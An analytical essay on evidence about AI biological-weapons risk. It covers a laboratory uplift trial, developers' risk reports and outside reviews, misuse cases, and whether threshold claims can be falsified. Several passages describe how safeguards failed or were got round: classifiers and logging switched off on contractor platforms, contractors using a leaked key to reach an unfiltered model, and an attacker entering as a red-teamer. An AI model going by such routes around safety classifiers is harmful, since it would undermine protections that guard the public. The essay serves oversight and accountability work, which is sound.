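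This estimate deserves less weight than the registered comparison, because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded. It also depends heavily on the easiest tasks, measuring liquids and growing cells, which account for 78% of all the successes in the trial. The estimate for harder tasks therefore assumes that models help with them in a similar way. The DNA task gives some reason to doubt this, since slightly fewer people succeeded at it with models than without.

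For the three central tasks together, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Five people succeeded with the internet only, so that ratio would mean six or seven successes, but anything from three to twelve would be plausible.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the liquid-handling one into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were reached by a larger share of the model group than of the control group. On average, the model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with models completed the cell task, compared with 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, although OpenAI had done so in 2024. A Bonferroni correction across the four later tasks would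 have made the difference non-significant.

### Where the models fell short

The participants' records help explain why models that outscore experts on written tests made so little difference here. On the DNA task, models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. An expert might have noticed the errors, but Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know enough to do so.

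Participants may also have used the models poorly. As many as 40% may never have uploaded a picture to a model, though the researchers could not count pictures sent to Claude. But participants who used models more were not clearly better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the outcome. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

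Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. This result supports Brent and McKelvey's view that developers and others have relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It gives less support to their claim that chatbots remove the barrier, since a video can show a beginner what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

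### What the trial means for the 2025 announcements

Participants could choose among the leading models of three developers, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The models ran without safety classifiers. The paper does not mention removing the models' trained refusals, but the laboratory work was harmless, so the models would have had little to refuse.

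Participants switched freely between models, so the result is an average over all of them and cannot be attributed to Claude Opus 4 or o3 alone. It applies least well to ChatGPT agent, which Hong and colleagues do not list among the models used. OpenAI's June 2025 forecast, also reported by Fortune, was about successors to o3. Participants had access to one of these, GPT-5, for only about two weeks.

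The participants, mostly science and engineering students, closely resemble the people described in Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold. The tasks match the thresholds less closely. Hong and colleagues made success easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and not asking anyone to join the steps together. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help, which the participants could not do.

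A sceptic can fairly call this the best public evidence against the developers' warnings. The models had beaten virologists on written questions and ran without filters, yet people who used them for eight weeks completed the central tasks no more often than people with a search engine. The specialists who predicted 27% were badly wrong, so their intuitions about AI and laboratory work deserve less trust. The result also supports OpenAI's much-criticised decision in April 2025 to keep o3 below High.

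A defender of the warnings can reply that Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed only that they could not rule out serious uplift. A trial that would probably have missed a doubling of the odds cannot rule it out either. Hong and colleagues say their results may be unsuitable as a worst-case estimate because users and tools will improve. Nine near-beginners completed the central tasks without a teacher, so the baseline success rate is not zero, and even a modest multiplier would matter if many people tried.

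How much a gain from AI would matter depends on its size in percentage points. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its conclusion on a case in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. In the laboratory trial, the upper limit on the gain for the central tasks was 6.9 points, and those tasks were simplified work with a harmless virus. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave less laboratory help than in GovAI's case, at least to people working alone for two months.

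On balance, the sceptics have the stronger argument about whether those models had crossed a threshold. The trial makes a large effect on novices unlikely, and it weakens any claim of danger that rests mainly on written tests. It does not undermine the precautionary decisions Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2025, because the companies needed only to be unable to rule out the danger, and they decided before the trial had produced any results.

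The same caution applies to the developers' 2026 models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about ten percentage points higher than o3 on SecureBio's virology test. The laboratory trial is a good reason not to assume that a model with a higher score would give a beginner more help with laboratory work, but it cannot rule this out for GPT-5.6 Sol, which its participants never used.

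## Evidence that developers hold, and the outsiders allowed to see it

Hong and colleagues published the counts from the 2025 laboratory trial, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Developers hold other evidence that readers cannot check, such as notes from sessions with experts, records of their own security failures and logs of what customers ask their models. Much of what the public knows about this evidence comes from Anthropic, which published risk reports in February and August 2026 and an account of misuse in September. A few outsiders have seen more than the public versions.

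### What a risk report contains

A risk report goes further than a system card by rating the risk that remains after the company's safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, each report must describe how people might cause a catastrophe with the models, what the tests showed, which safeguards were active and how well they worked. The company must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk and how its safeguards have changed since the previous report.

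In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Such ratings depend on both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so a model that could help a beginner make a weapon may still earn a low rating if its classifiers block the help. A reader who accepts Anthropic's account of a model's abilities therefore still needs to know whether the classifiers were working.

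Anthropic may remove dangerous information and trade secrets from the public version, as well as material withheld for legal reasons or to protect someone's privacy. The February report withholds one entire appendix and leaves its title out of the table of contents. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. This makes an outright false statement riskier for the company, but these readers are all its employees.

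### Reviews by METR and SecureBio

In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 could cause a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, all the text it had removed from the public version.

METR later reviewed one section of the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic based part of this argument on a survey about how people inside the company used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had overlooked the possibility that models could greatly speed up AI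 research, with some of the same dangers, well before they fully automated it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. METR then wrote a second version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to reflect changes that Anthropic intended to make, but it recommends that readers use the original.

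METR's criticism shows that a reviewer with access can accept a developer's conclusion and still find that the report fails to support it. The criticism does not carry over directly to the biological ratings, which depend on different evidence. In biology, a reviewer would also have less outside evidence to rely on. Many people would probably have noticed if a model had automated a field of research, so the absence of public reports is evidence that this has not happened. Somebody trying to make a weapon would keep quiet about it, which makes a lack of reports much weaker evidence that nobody is using a model to do so.

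SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological risk assessment in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It had access to the unpublished data behind the assessment and got answers to follow-up questions. A reviewer with that access can examine things that readers of the system cards cannot, including what the experts wrote after working with a model and how Anthropic gets from a test score to an estimate of real-world risk. SecureBio also licenses its tests to developers, so it is not entirely independent of the companies it judges.

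Anthropic's policy now sets terms for a full outside review:

- Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation.
- They see the whole report, apart from passages that Anthropic has to withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights.
- Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, on its redactions as well as its reasoning.
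- They must keep confidential information to themselves, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

These terms are better than the ones METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews, and it calls the practice an experiment.

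### The trust that can demand a review

Crossing a biological threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to obtain such a review. The company could therefore publish a biological rating that outsiders cannot assess and still comply with its policy.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can close this gap by requesting an outside review of a risk report or any section of one. Anthropic must then arrange the review, and the trust must approve the reviewers. The trust gained the power to request reviews through a policy change on 29 April 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). But the review can be private, so the public might learn nothing from it.

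The trust had not used this power by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR's review of the February report therefore depended on Anthropic agreeing to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that in the trust's place he would ask for a review next time at the latest. He also thought the August report was a moderately good sign, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

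According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to people who want to make novel weapons, but do not meet the CB-2 threshold. The difference between giving significant uplift and substituting for a scarce expert is a matter of judgement, and an outside reviewer would have needed to read the notes from the experts' sessions to check it.

Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft report, and it published the review. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's assessment, produced in 24 minutes, was favourable overall but included three criticisms. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and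 published the report unchanged.

This exercise is a useful quick check for inconsistencies, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the result. It cannot replace an independent review, because Anthropic trained the model and decided what it could access. Readers cannot tell whether the criticism of the redaction is right, because they do not know what the incident was.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

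The August report also disclosed a failure in the safeguards that Anthropic had presented as its main protection against biological misuse. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers, and it uses this work in training. From May 2025, when it first released a model with ASL-3 protections, until April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any of these conversations. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

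The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking, as well as the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers described in CB-1. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

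To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of this, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, look for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had typed. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None, as far as The Next Web reports |
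| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right, but the search is weaker evidence for it than the large numbers make it seem. Staff could find false alarms by reading flagged transcripts, but to estimate how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, they would have had to read a sample of the unflagged ones. The choice of transcripts is also odd. Anthropic had named red-teaming as a job through which an attacker might have got in, and a hostile red-teamer's requests would have looked much like those of other red-teamers,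 yet its staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If none of those 30 showed misuse, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow for misuse in almost one in ten of the red-teaming transcripts.

The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, after a tip from outside the company, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models for unassigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the model's weights or customers' data.

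Anthropic published its February report while the classifier gap was still open. It now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. This correction is compatible with its view that nobody was harmed, because a risk can be higher than estimated even if it causes no harm.

The old rating was wrong because Anthropic's assessors had not thought to ask about a channel that tens of thousands of people were using. Nothing in the episode suggests that Anthropic lied in February or misread its test results. An outside expert who read the full, unredacted February report would probably have missed the problem too, because the report did not discuss that channel. To verify a claim about safeguards, someone therefore has to examine the systems themselves and check where the classifiers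 are running, not just read the report.

Anthropic drew a similar lesson, writing that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". That warning applies to its current ratings as well. The Next Web found that no other developer had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the discovery doesn't show that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors.

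The danger of the gap also depended on what the models could do. In the laboratory trial, the models of mid-2025 gave novices at most modest help with practical work, so a contractor with an unfiltered model at that time would probably not have got far. The trial is much less reassuring about Mythos Preview.

### Five biology cases

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, about what some of its users had been trying to do. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from espionage to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biology. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

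| Research | Claude's part, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute | Classifiers blocked the original request for help with a grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Data analysis, study planning and editing, all by older or smaller models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
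| Molecules derived from venoms, for both paralysing and painkilling effects | Help with a catalogue of molecules and a system for improving them |
| Redesigned toxins for a national programme | Help with the work, including progress reports that the researcher wanted kept vague |

The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them might put them in danger, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It banned their accounts without determining whether the research was legitimate. It had reasons for suspicion, such as the military institute in the first case and the deliberate vagueness in the last. But the same experiments could contribute to a vaccine or a drug, and the orthopoxvirus proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus.

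Anthropic also emphasises that the researchers hid their locations and identities. This is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it sounds, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned. A scientist there who wanted help with a harmless paper would also have had to hide. The concealment shows that the researchers were willing to break Anthropic's rules to use Claude, but it does not show what they wanted to use it for.

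The company argues that capable attackers will usually have a respectable explanation for their work. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The example is a good reason not to clear someone just because their project looks peaceful, but it doesn't help identify which of today's peaceful-looking projects are covers for harmful work.

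Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports a broader figure from the same document. Over 30 days, Anthropic identified about 35 "distinct research efforts" that might be worrying, again without knowing whether they were harmful. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary biology projects there were in the same period, or what share of the 35 a panel of outside biologists would also have found suspicious.

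The number of worrying projects could also be higher, because Anthropic does not see every conversation. The platform in the chikungunya case sent its traffic through a service that does not retain customers' conversations, and the contractor platforms' logging was off for a time. Even an outsider with full access to Anthropic's logs would therefore be missing the same evidence.

### Attempts and abilities

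The five cases are evidence that some scientists want AI help with research that could be dangerous, but they provide much less evidence about whether the help makes a difference. In *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, CBS News blurred this distinction by reporting that the cases "provide evidence of capability". Anthropic used that phrase to describe its evaluations, which it contrasted with evidence of how people use models in the real world.

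In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and seems to have had access to virus samples, which makes this one of the more alarming attempts. But Anthropic estimated that Claude's contribution was mainly clerical and the uplift limited, because the company's classifiers had confined the researcher to its weakest models. In the chikungunya case, the classifiers blocked the original request, so the case provides no evidence of what the model could have done.

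Claude Opus 5's grant application is better evidence of ability. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans, and Anthropic's classifiers allowed this because the proposal aimed to weaken the virus. But writing a proposal is much less than doing the experiments, and Anthropic does not report how good the proposal was or whether it won funding. The user's laboratory presumably employed people who could have written one without the model, though more slowly. None of the cases includes a comparison with what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude.

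These users are also professionals with laboratories, closer to the well-resourced teams in CB-2 than to the people in the novice thresholds. The cases therefore do little to support the claim that a model could enable a science graduate to make a weapon. They better support the concern, which SecureBio's testers had already raised about OpenAI's models, that skilled people have the most to gain.

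In the misuse report, Anthropic also wrote that its tests "clearly showed" that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That claim is firmer than Anthropic's thin published evidence on Claude Opus 4 and skilled users allows. Anthropic was suitably cautious about newer models, saying that it could no longer give the same assurance and had therefore released Claude Fable 5 with stricter limits on biological questions.

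### How experts reacted

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, reviewed the misuse report before its release and found it chilling. Céline Gounder, a physician, said in *Anthropic report* (2026) that she was "very, very worried". She noted that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that no law would have obliged it to. Others, including Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, and François Belloux, a computational biologist at University College London, thought that current chatbots changed the risk little.

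The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Someone can be alarmed that laboratories are secretly working on dangerous viruses and want the best American models for it, while also believing the laboratories would do the same work without a chatbot. So far, the sceptics have the stronger argument about what the models add. Anthropic stated how much uplift its models gave in only one of the first three cases, calling it "limited". For the others, readers have a description of the help but no measure of its effect. But the sceptics' view is about current chatbots, and the bird flu researcher was using models well behind the best available.

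Neither side can settle the matter from the published text, because Anthropic removed the details that a virologist would need to tell an ordinary project from a worrying one, such as the specific agents and techniques. Withholding them from the public may be right, but Anthropic could show them to a few independent virologists and publish how many of the five projects they found suspicious. That count would reveal nothing dangerous, and readers would no longer have to rely on Anthropic's judgement alone.

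### The promise to embed outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These promises are less than a month old, and their usefulness for biology will depend on the terms. Evaluators who only read finished reports would have missed the contractor platforms, as Anthropic's own assessors did. To catch such a gap, evaluators would need to choose which systems to inspect and to see raw traffic as well as summaries. Their team would also need to include biologists and have the right to publish a disagreement without the company's consent.

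## Whether the claims can be proved wrong

Even an evaluator with full access can test a developer's claim only if some finding would count against it. Critics suspect that some of the developers' statements about biological risk fit every possible finding, which would make them unfalsifiable. This matters because such warnings influence governments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* links official interest in the subject, including tests by the American and British AI safety institutes, to a flurry of news reports that often featured the heads of companies and think tanks.

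### A warning that survives every result

Suppose a developer says it cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A high test score makes the danger look more likely, but if the score is low, the developer can reply that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. If a trial finds that the model makes no difference, the developer can reply that the trial was too small or used models that are now out of date. Each reply can be correct, and both objections to trials apply to the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues. But if the developer always accepts one of these replies, it will never have to withdraw the warning.

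Real-world events are unlikely to settle the matter either. Successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, and the few people who want to commit one seldom have the skills. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of an attack is 1% without AI and 2% with it. The chance of an attack-free decade would be about 90% without AI and 82% with it, so such a decade would be poor evidence about whether AI had doubled the risk. A developer could also credit its safeguards for the lack of attacks, but the record would look the same if its model had never been dangerous.

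Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, on his blog thezvi, that the lack of a big disaster so far "only modestly mitigates the underlying rise" in risk. He was discussing models that act against their makers' intentions, but the reasoning also applies to biology. He is right that the absence of attacks is weak evidence of safety, so sceptics cannot prove that the danger is imaginary by waiting.

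SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the warning signs for cyberattacks were relatively clear, whereas dangerous biological ability is "harder to observe, measure, and understand".

Reassurances can be just as hard to refute, because a developer that places its model below a threshold can point to whichever part of the work the model has not been shown to do. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about Anthropic, arguing that "proxy evidence can always be framed as suggestive but insufficient". The problem it describes is unfalsifiability, though the post does not use the word. Reed and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in the three reports they graded.

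### Why a high score settles so little

A low score on a written test could in principle refute a warning that a model is dangerous, but low scores are unlikely on saturated tests, where even harmless models usually score high. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would score high 99% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time. A high score then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1.1 (99/90), while a low score divides them by 10 (10% versus 1%).

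The table applies these figures to someone who initially sees a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. It also includes another hypothetical test that better separates the two kinds of model.

| Imaginary test | Dangerous model scores high | Harmless model scores high | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 99% | 90% | 22% | 2% |
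| Not saturated | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |

A low score on the saturated test would be very informative, but even a harmless model would get one only 10% of the time. Running more saturated tests doesn't help much. If five such tests were independent, high scores on all of them would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 29%. The increase would be smaller if the tests shared authors and assumptions.

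Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scored 47% on the virology questions with images, where experts average 22.1%. Its predecessor had scored 50%, and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview 57.4%. The scores still help to rank the models, but the expert average no longer separates them because all three are above it.

On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 77% and 89%. In 2025, Anthropic used 80% as its line for ruling in ASL-3 abilities, but by 2026 it was describing 80% as a benchmark of "notable capability". The change has little practical effect while the safeguards stay in place, but outsiders can no longer tell what Anthropic would have to conclude from a score above 80%. Anthropic also said that once it has safeguards in place for a threshold, it may publish less analysis of whether a model has crossed that threshold.

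Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics developed a harder test for the upper threshold. The model uses a small set of measurements of RNA sequences to predict how other sequences will perform and to design new ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 skilled people, and Anthropic set two benchmarks, at the 75th percentile of their results and at the best result.

Opus 4.8 missed the lower benchmark on design but beat the 90th percentile on prediction. Anthropic calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new sequences, so it too can only rule that ability out.

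Anthropic had also found two other ways of scoring the task that distinguished better between its recent models. On the original prediction measure, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview scored 0.768. On the new prediction measure, which covers only the best-performing sequences, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview scored 0.214. A company could therefore make either model look stronger by choosing its measure after seeing the results. Anthropic had less room to do this because it published both sets of scores and kept its benchmarks on the original measures.

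### How the upper threshold changed

A fixed score is useful only if the threshold it relates to also stays the same. Anthropic has described its upper biological threshold in three different ways since March 2025.

| Date | Policy version | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Substantially improve the weapons development of state programmes with moderate resources |
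| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make or obtain and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could manage without a world-leading specialist, for weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more |

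The two versions from April 2026 kept February's wording, and version 3.4, from July, kept May's. In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic said it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days after the change, in the system card for Opus 4.8, it called the new wording "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that its past arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

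Mowshowitz rejected that description under the heading "Move That Goalpost". He called the new version "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and a weakening of the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, likewise calls it "a revision that raises the bar".

They are right that "clarification" is a poor description, because replacing an expert is a different ability from helping one. But "strictly harder" is not quite accurate. The old wording required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the new one also includes comparably destructive ones. A model that could replace the specialist for one of these would meet the new definition and perhaps not the old one. The requirement for the model's own contribution did become stricter, and Anthropic's tests and expert sessions examine that contribution.

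Mowshowitz's main objection is that the new wording treats the shortage of top specialists as the only barrier that matters. He thinks many smaller barriers also protect the public, and that a well-funded state programme might succeed with second-tier virologists. A model that removed several of those smaller barriers could make an attack much easier without replacing a leading expert. In his August commentary on thezvi, he called Anthropic's scenario a reasonable primary one but worried about considering no others.

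The new wording does have the advantage of being easier to test, because "functionally substitute" implies a comparison between the model and a specialist, while "significantly help" leaves open how much help is significant. Researchers could give a harmless design problem to teams of recent PhDs, some with the model and others with a leading specialist, and have graders compare the work without knowing which teams had the model. The trial would be small because so few suitable specialists exist, but if the teams with the model clearly did better, the result would be hard to dismiss.

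### The statements of February and June

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet "provide uplift to already well-resourced actors" in making novel weapons. Evidence of such uplift would have proved this judgement wrong.

In June, two weeks after the rewording, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The kind of evidence that would have overturned February's statement no longer ruled out that judgment.

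This does not prove that Mythos 5 had crossed the old threshold. February's wording required uplift that extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19, and Anthropic did not say in June that the uplift went that far. The published explanation for the rewording does not mention Mythos 5, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model. But Anthropic's assurance that its old arguments still worked covered only earlier models. Anthropic could answer whether Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold by publishing a verdict under both wordings. Mowshowitz had already asked the company to say openly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

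Anthropic also seems to have handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. In May 2025, it treated Claude Opus 4 as if it might have crossed the lower threshold because it could not rule that out. In June 2026, it had serious doubts about the upper threshold but announced that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. An unclear judgement does not necessarily mean that Anthropic could not rule the threshold out, but the company never explained how much doubt would have changed its conclusion.

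### One missing step is enough

The LessWrong post on warning levels explains why this kind of threshold favours a finding of "not crossed". Developers can ethically test only parts of the process, but they need evidence that the model is close to handling all of it before they can announce a crossing. They can deny one by identifying a single part that is missing or uncertain. The post says this bias can arise "without bad faith".

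The May wording lists four stages, from designing an agent to disseminating it. If assessors thought a model had an 80% chance of being good enough at each stage, and the stages were independent, the chance that it was good enough at all four would be only 41%. The assessors could then honestly report that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, even though it was probably good enough at each stage. These figures are also invented, and in practice a model that is good at one stage is likely to be good at the others, which would raise the 41%.

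Anthropic sometimes extends a "not crossed" judgement from one model to another. It placed Opus 4.8 below CB-2 mainly because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which it had already placed there. It therefore ran only automated tests, with no new expert sessions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that this reasoning holds only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in any relevant respect, but Opus 4.8 had beaten the older model on parts of two tests.

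That objection is fair, though the margin on one of the tests was tiny. The post is less convincing when it treats the rewording as another reason for new tests. If the new threshold is harder to reach, as the post says, a model below the old threshold should also be below the new one. More seriously, any error in the judgement about Mythos Preview would carry over to Opus 4.8, and automated tests alone would be unlikely to reveal it.

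### What "cannot be ruled out" commits a developer to

The best reply to the charge is that a precautionary announcement reports a decision and the uncertainty behind it. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's description of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as "a precautionary and provisional action". Someone who buys fire insurance is not predicting a fire, so a year without one does not show that buying it was a mistake. Whether the precaution did enough good to justify its drawbacks is a separate question.

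The statement "we cannot rule this out" is a claim about the available evidence, and better evidence could overturn it, such as a demanding test that the model clearly failed or a trial large enough to exclude any worrying benefit. Developers have ruled the danger out for some models, so the statement does not fit every result. For example, Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4, with a measured uplift of 1.70, on the same day that it declined to clear Opus 4, with an uplift of 2.53.

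But the same trial is the critics' best example. Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, so readers could not have known beforehand that it would fail, or worked out where between 1.70 and 2.53 the real limit lay. Anthropic could have avoided this by requiring in advance that the whole margin of error fall below 2.8.

Even when an announcement is vague, the evidence behind it can be tested. Another laboratory can repeat a test and get a different score, a larger trial can give a different estimate of uplift, and a new panel of experts can rate the same answers differently. These findings would not show that a developer was wrong to call a step "precautionary", but they could remove the grounds for the precaution. It is therefore too strong to call most of the developers' warnings unfalsifiable. The charge is closer to the truth for newer models, because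 they no longer get the low scores on existing tests that would justify withdrawing a warning.

### Why Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance

Anthropic's original policy was closer to what the critics want. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2023 version used "if-then" commitments, which required stronger safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. The policy relied on evaluations specified beforehand, which the board had to approve.

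Rules that specific make it possible to identify a failure. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that in one domain it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin its policy required. Neither lapse seems dangerous, but an outsider can understand what the company had promised and how it fell short. Nobody could identify a comparable lapse if the company had promised only to make a strong argument.

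Anthropic dropped the prespecified evaluations that same month. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic was saying it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It admitted that companies might disagree about what makes a risk assessment good.

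These reasons have some merit, since a company that had tied itself permanently to the virology questions of 2024 would now be relying on a saturated test. But this supports replacing tests often, and a company can do that and still name the passing score before testing each new model. Anthropic's benchmarks for the RNA task show that this is possible even for the upper threshold. However, Anthropic has not published a rule for combining such results with expert opinion, and its finding for Mythos 5.1 depended "inordinately" on expert opinion, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

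### Which claims can fail

The developers' claims differ greatly in how exposed they are to contrary evidence.

| Claim | What could refute it | How far this is possible now |
|---|---|---|
| A model achieved a certain score | An outside tester repeats the test | Already happens for some virology tests |
| A model gives novices little or no practical help | A large trial with the outcome registered in advance | One trial exists, of mid-2025 models, and it was too small to exclude a doubling |
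| A developer cannot rule out the lower threshold | Clear failure on a demanding test, or a trial that excludes a level of uplift named beforehand | Possible in principle, but many tests are saturated |
| GPT-5.6 is below Critical on OpenAI's design tests | Scores above the published thresholds on most of the tests | Possible, because OpenAI published the thresholds and the rule |
| A Claude model has not crossed CB-2 | Teams with the model match teams with a leading specialist | Anthropic has set benchmarks for some tests, but no overall rule |
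| Safeguards keep the risk very low | Inspection finds a channel without them | Has happened: Anthropic raised its February rating |
| AI has made an attack more likely | A marked change in the number of attacks | Practically impossible within a few years |

The February rating is encouraging because it shows that a developer's reassurance can be proved wrong and that the developer may admit it. Claims about CB-2 have no check as simple as finding out where the classifiers are running. Of the developers' current claims about what their models can do, these are the hardest to test and would matter most if they were wrong.

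As a partial remedy, the LessWrong post on warning levels proposes that developers add intermediate thresholds to their main ones. These would be tied to things developers can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much human correction a model's work needs. Developers would decide in advance which results trigger which protections. A partial result would then be a reason to act, and a developer that did not act would have to explain why.

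The post leaves the exact levels to people with more expertise. Google DeepMind's alert threshold already works on a similar principle, but the company may move it after a model has triggered it. Mowshowitz expects companies to do much the same with any threshold that a model crosses in a way they consider harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants it to be much harder to change them when a decision is pending. Companies could meet this demand by judging each new model by both the old and new wording, at least until the next model arrives. If Anthropic had done this in June 2026, readers would know whether Mythos 5 was below the old threshold or only the new one.

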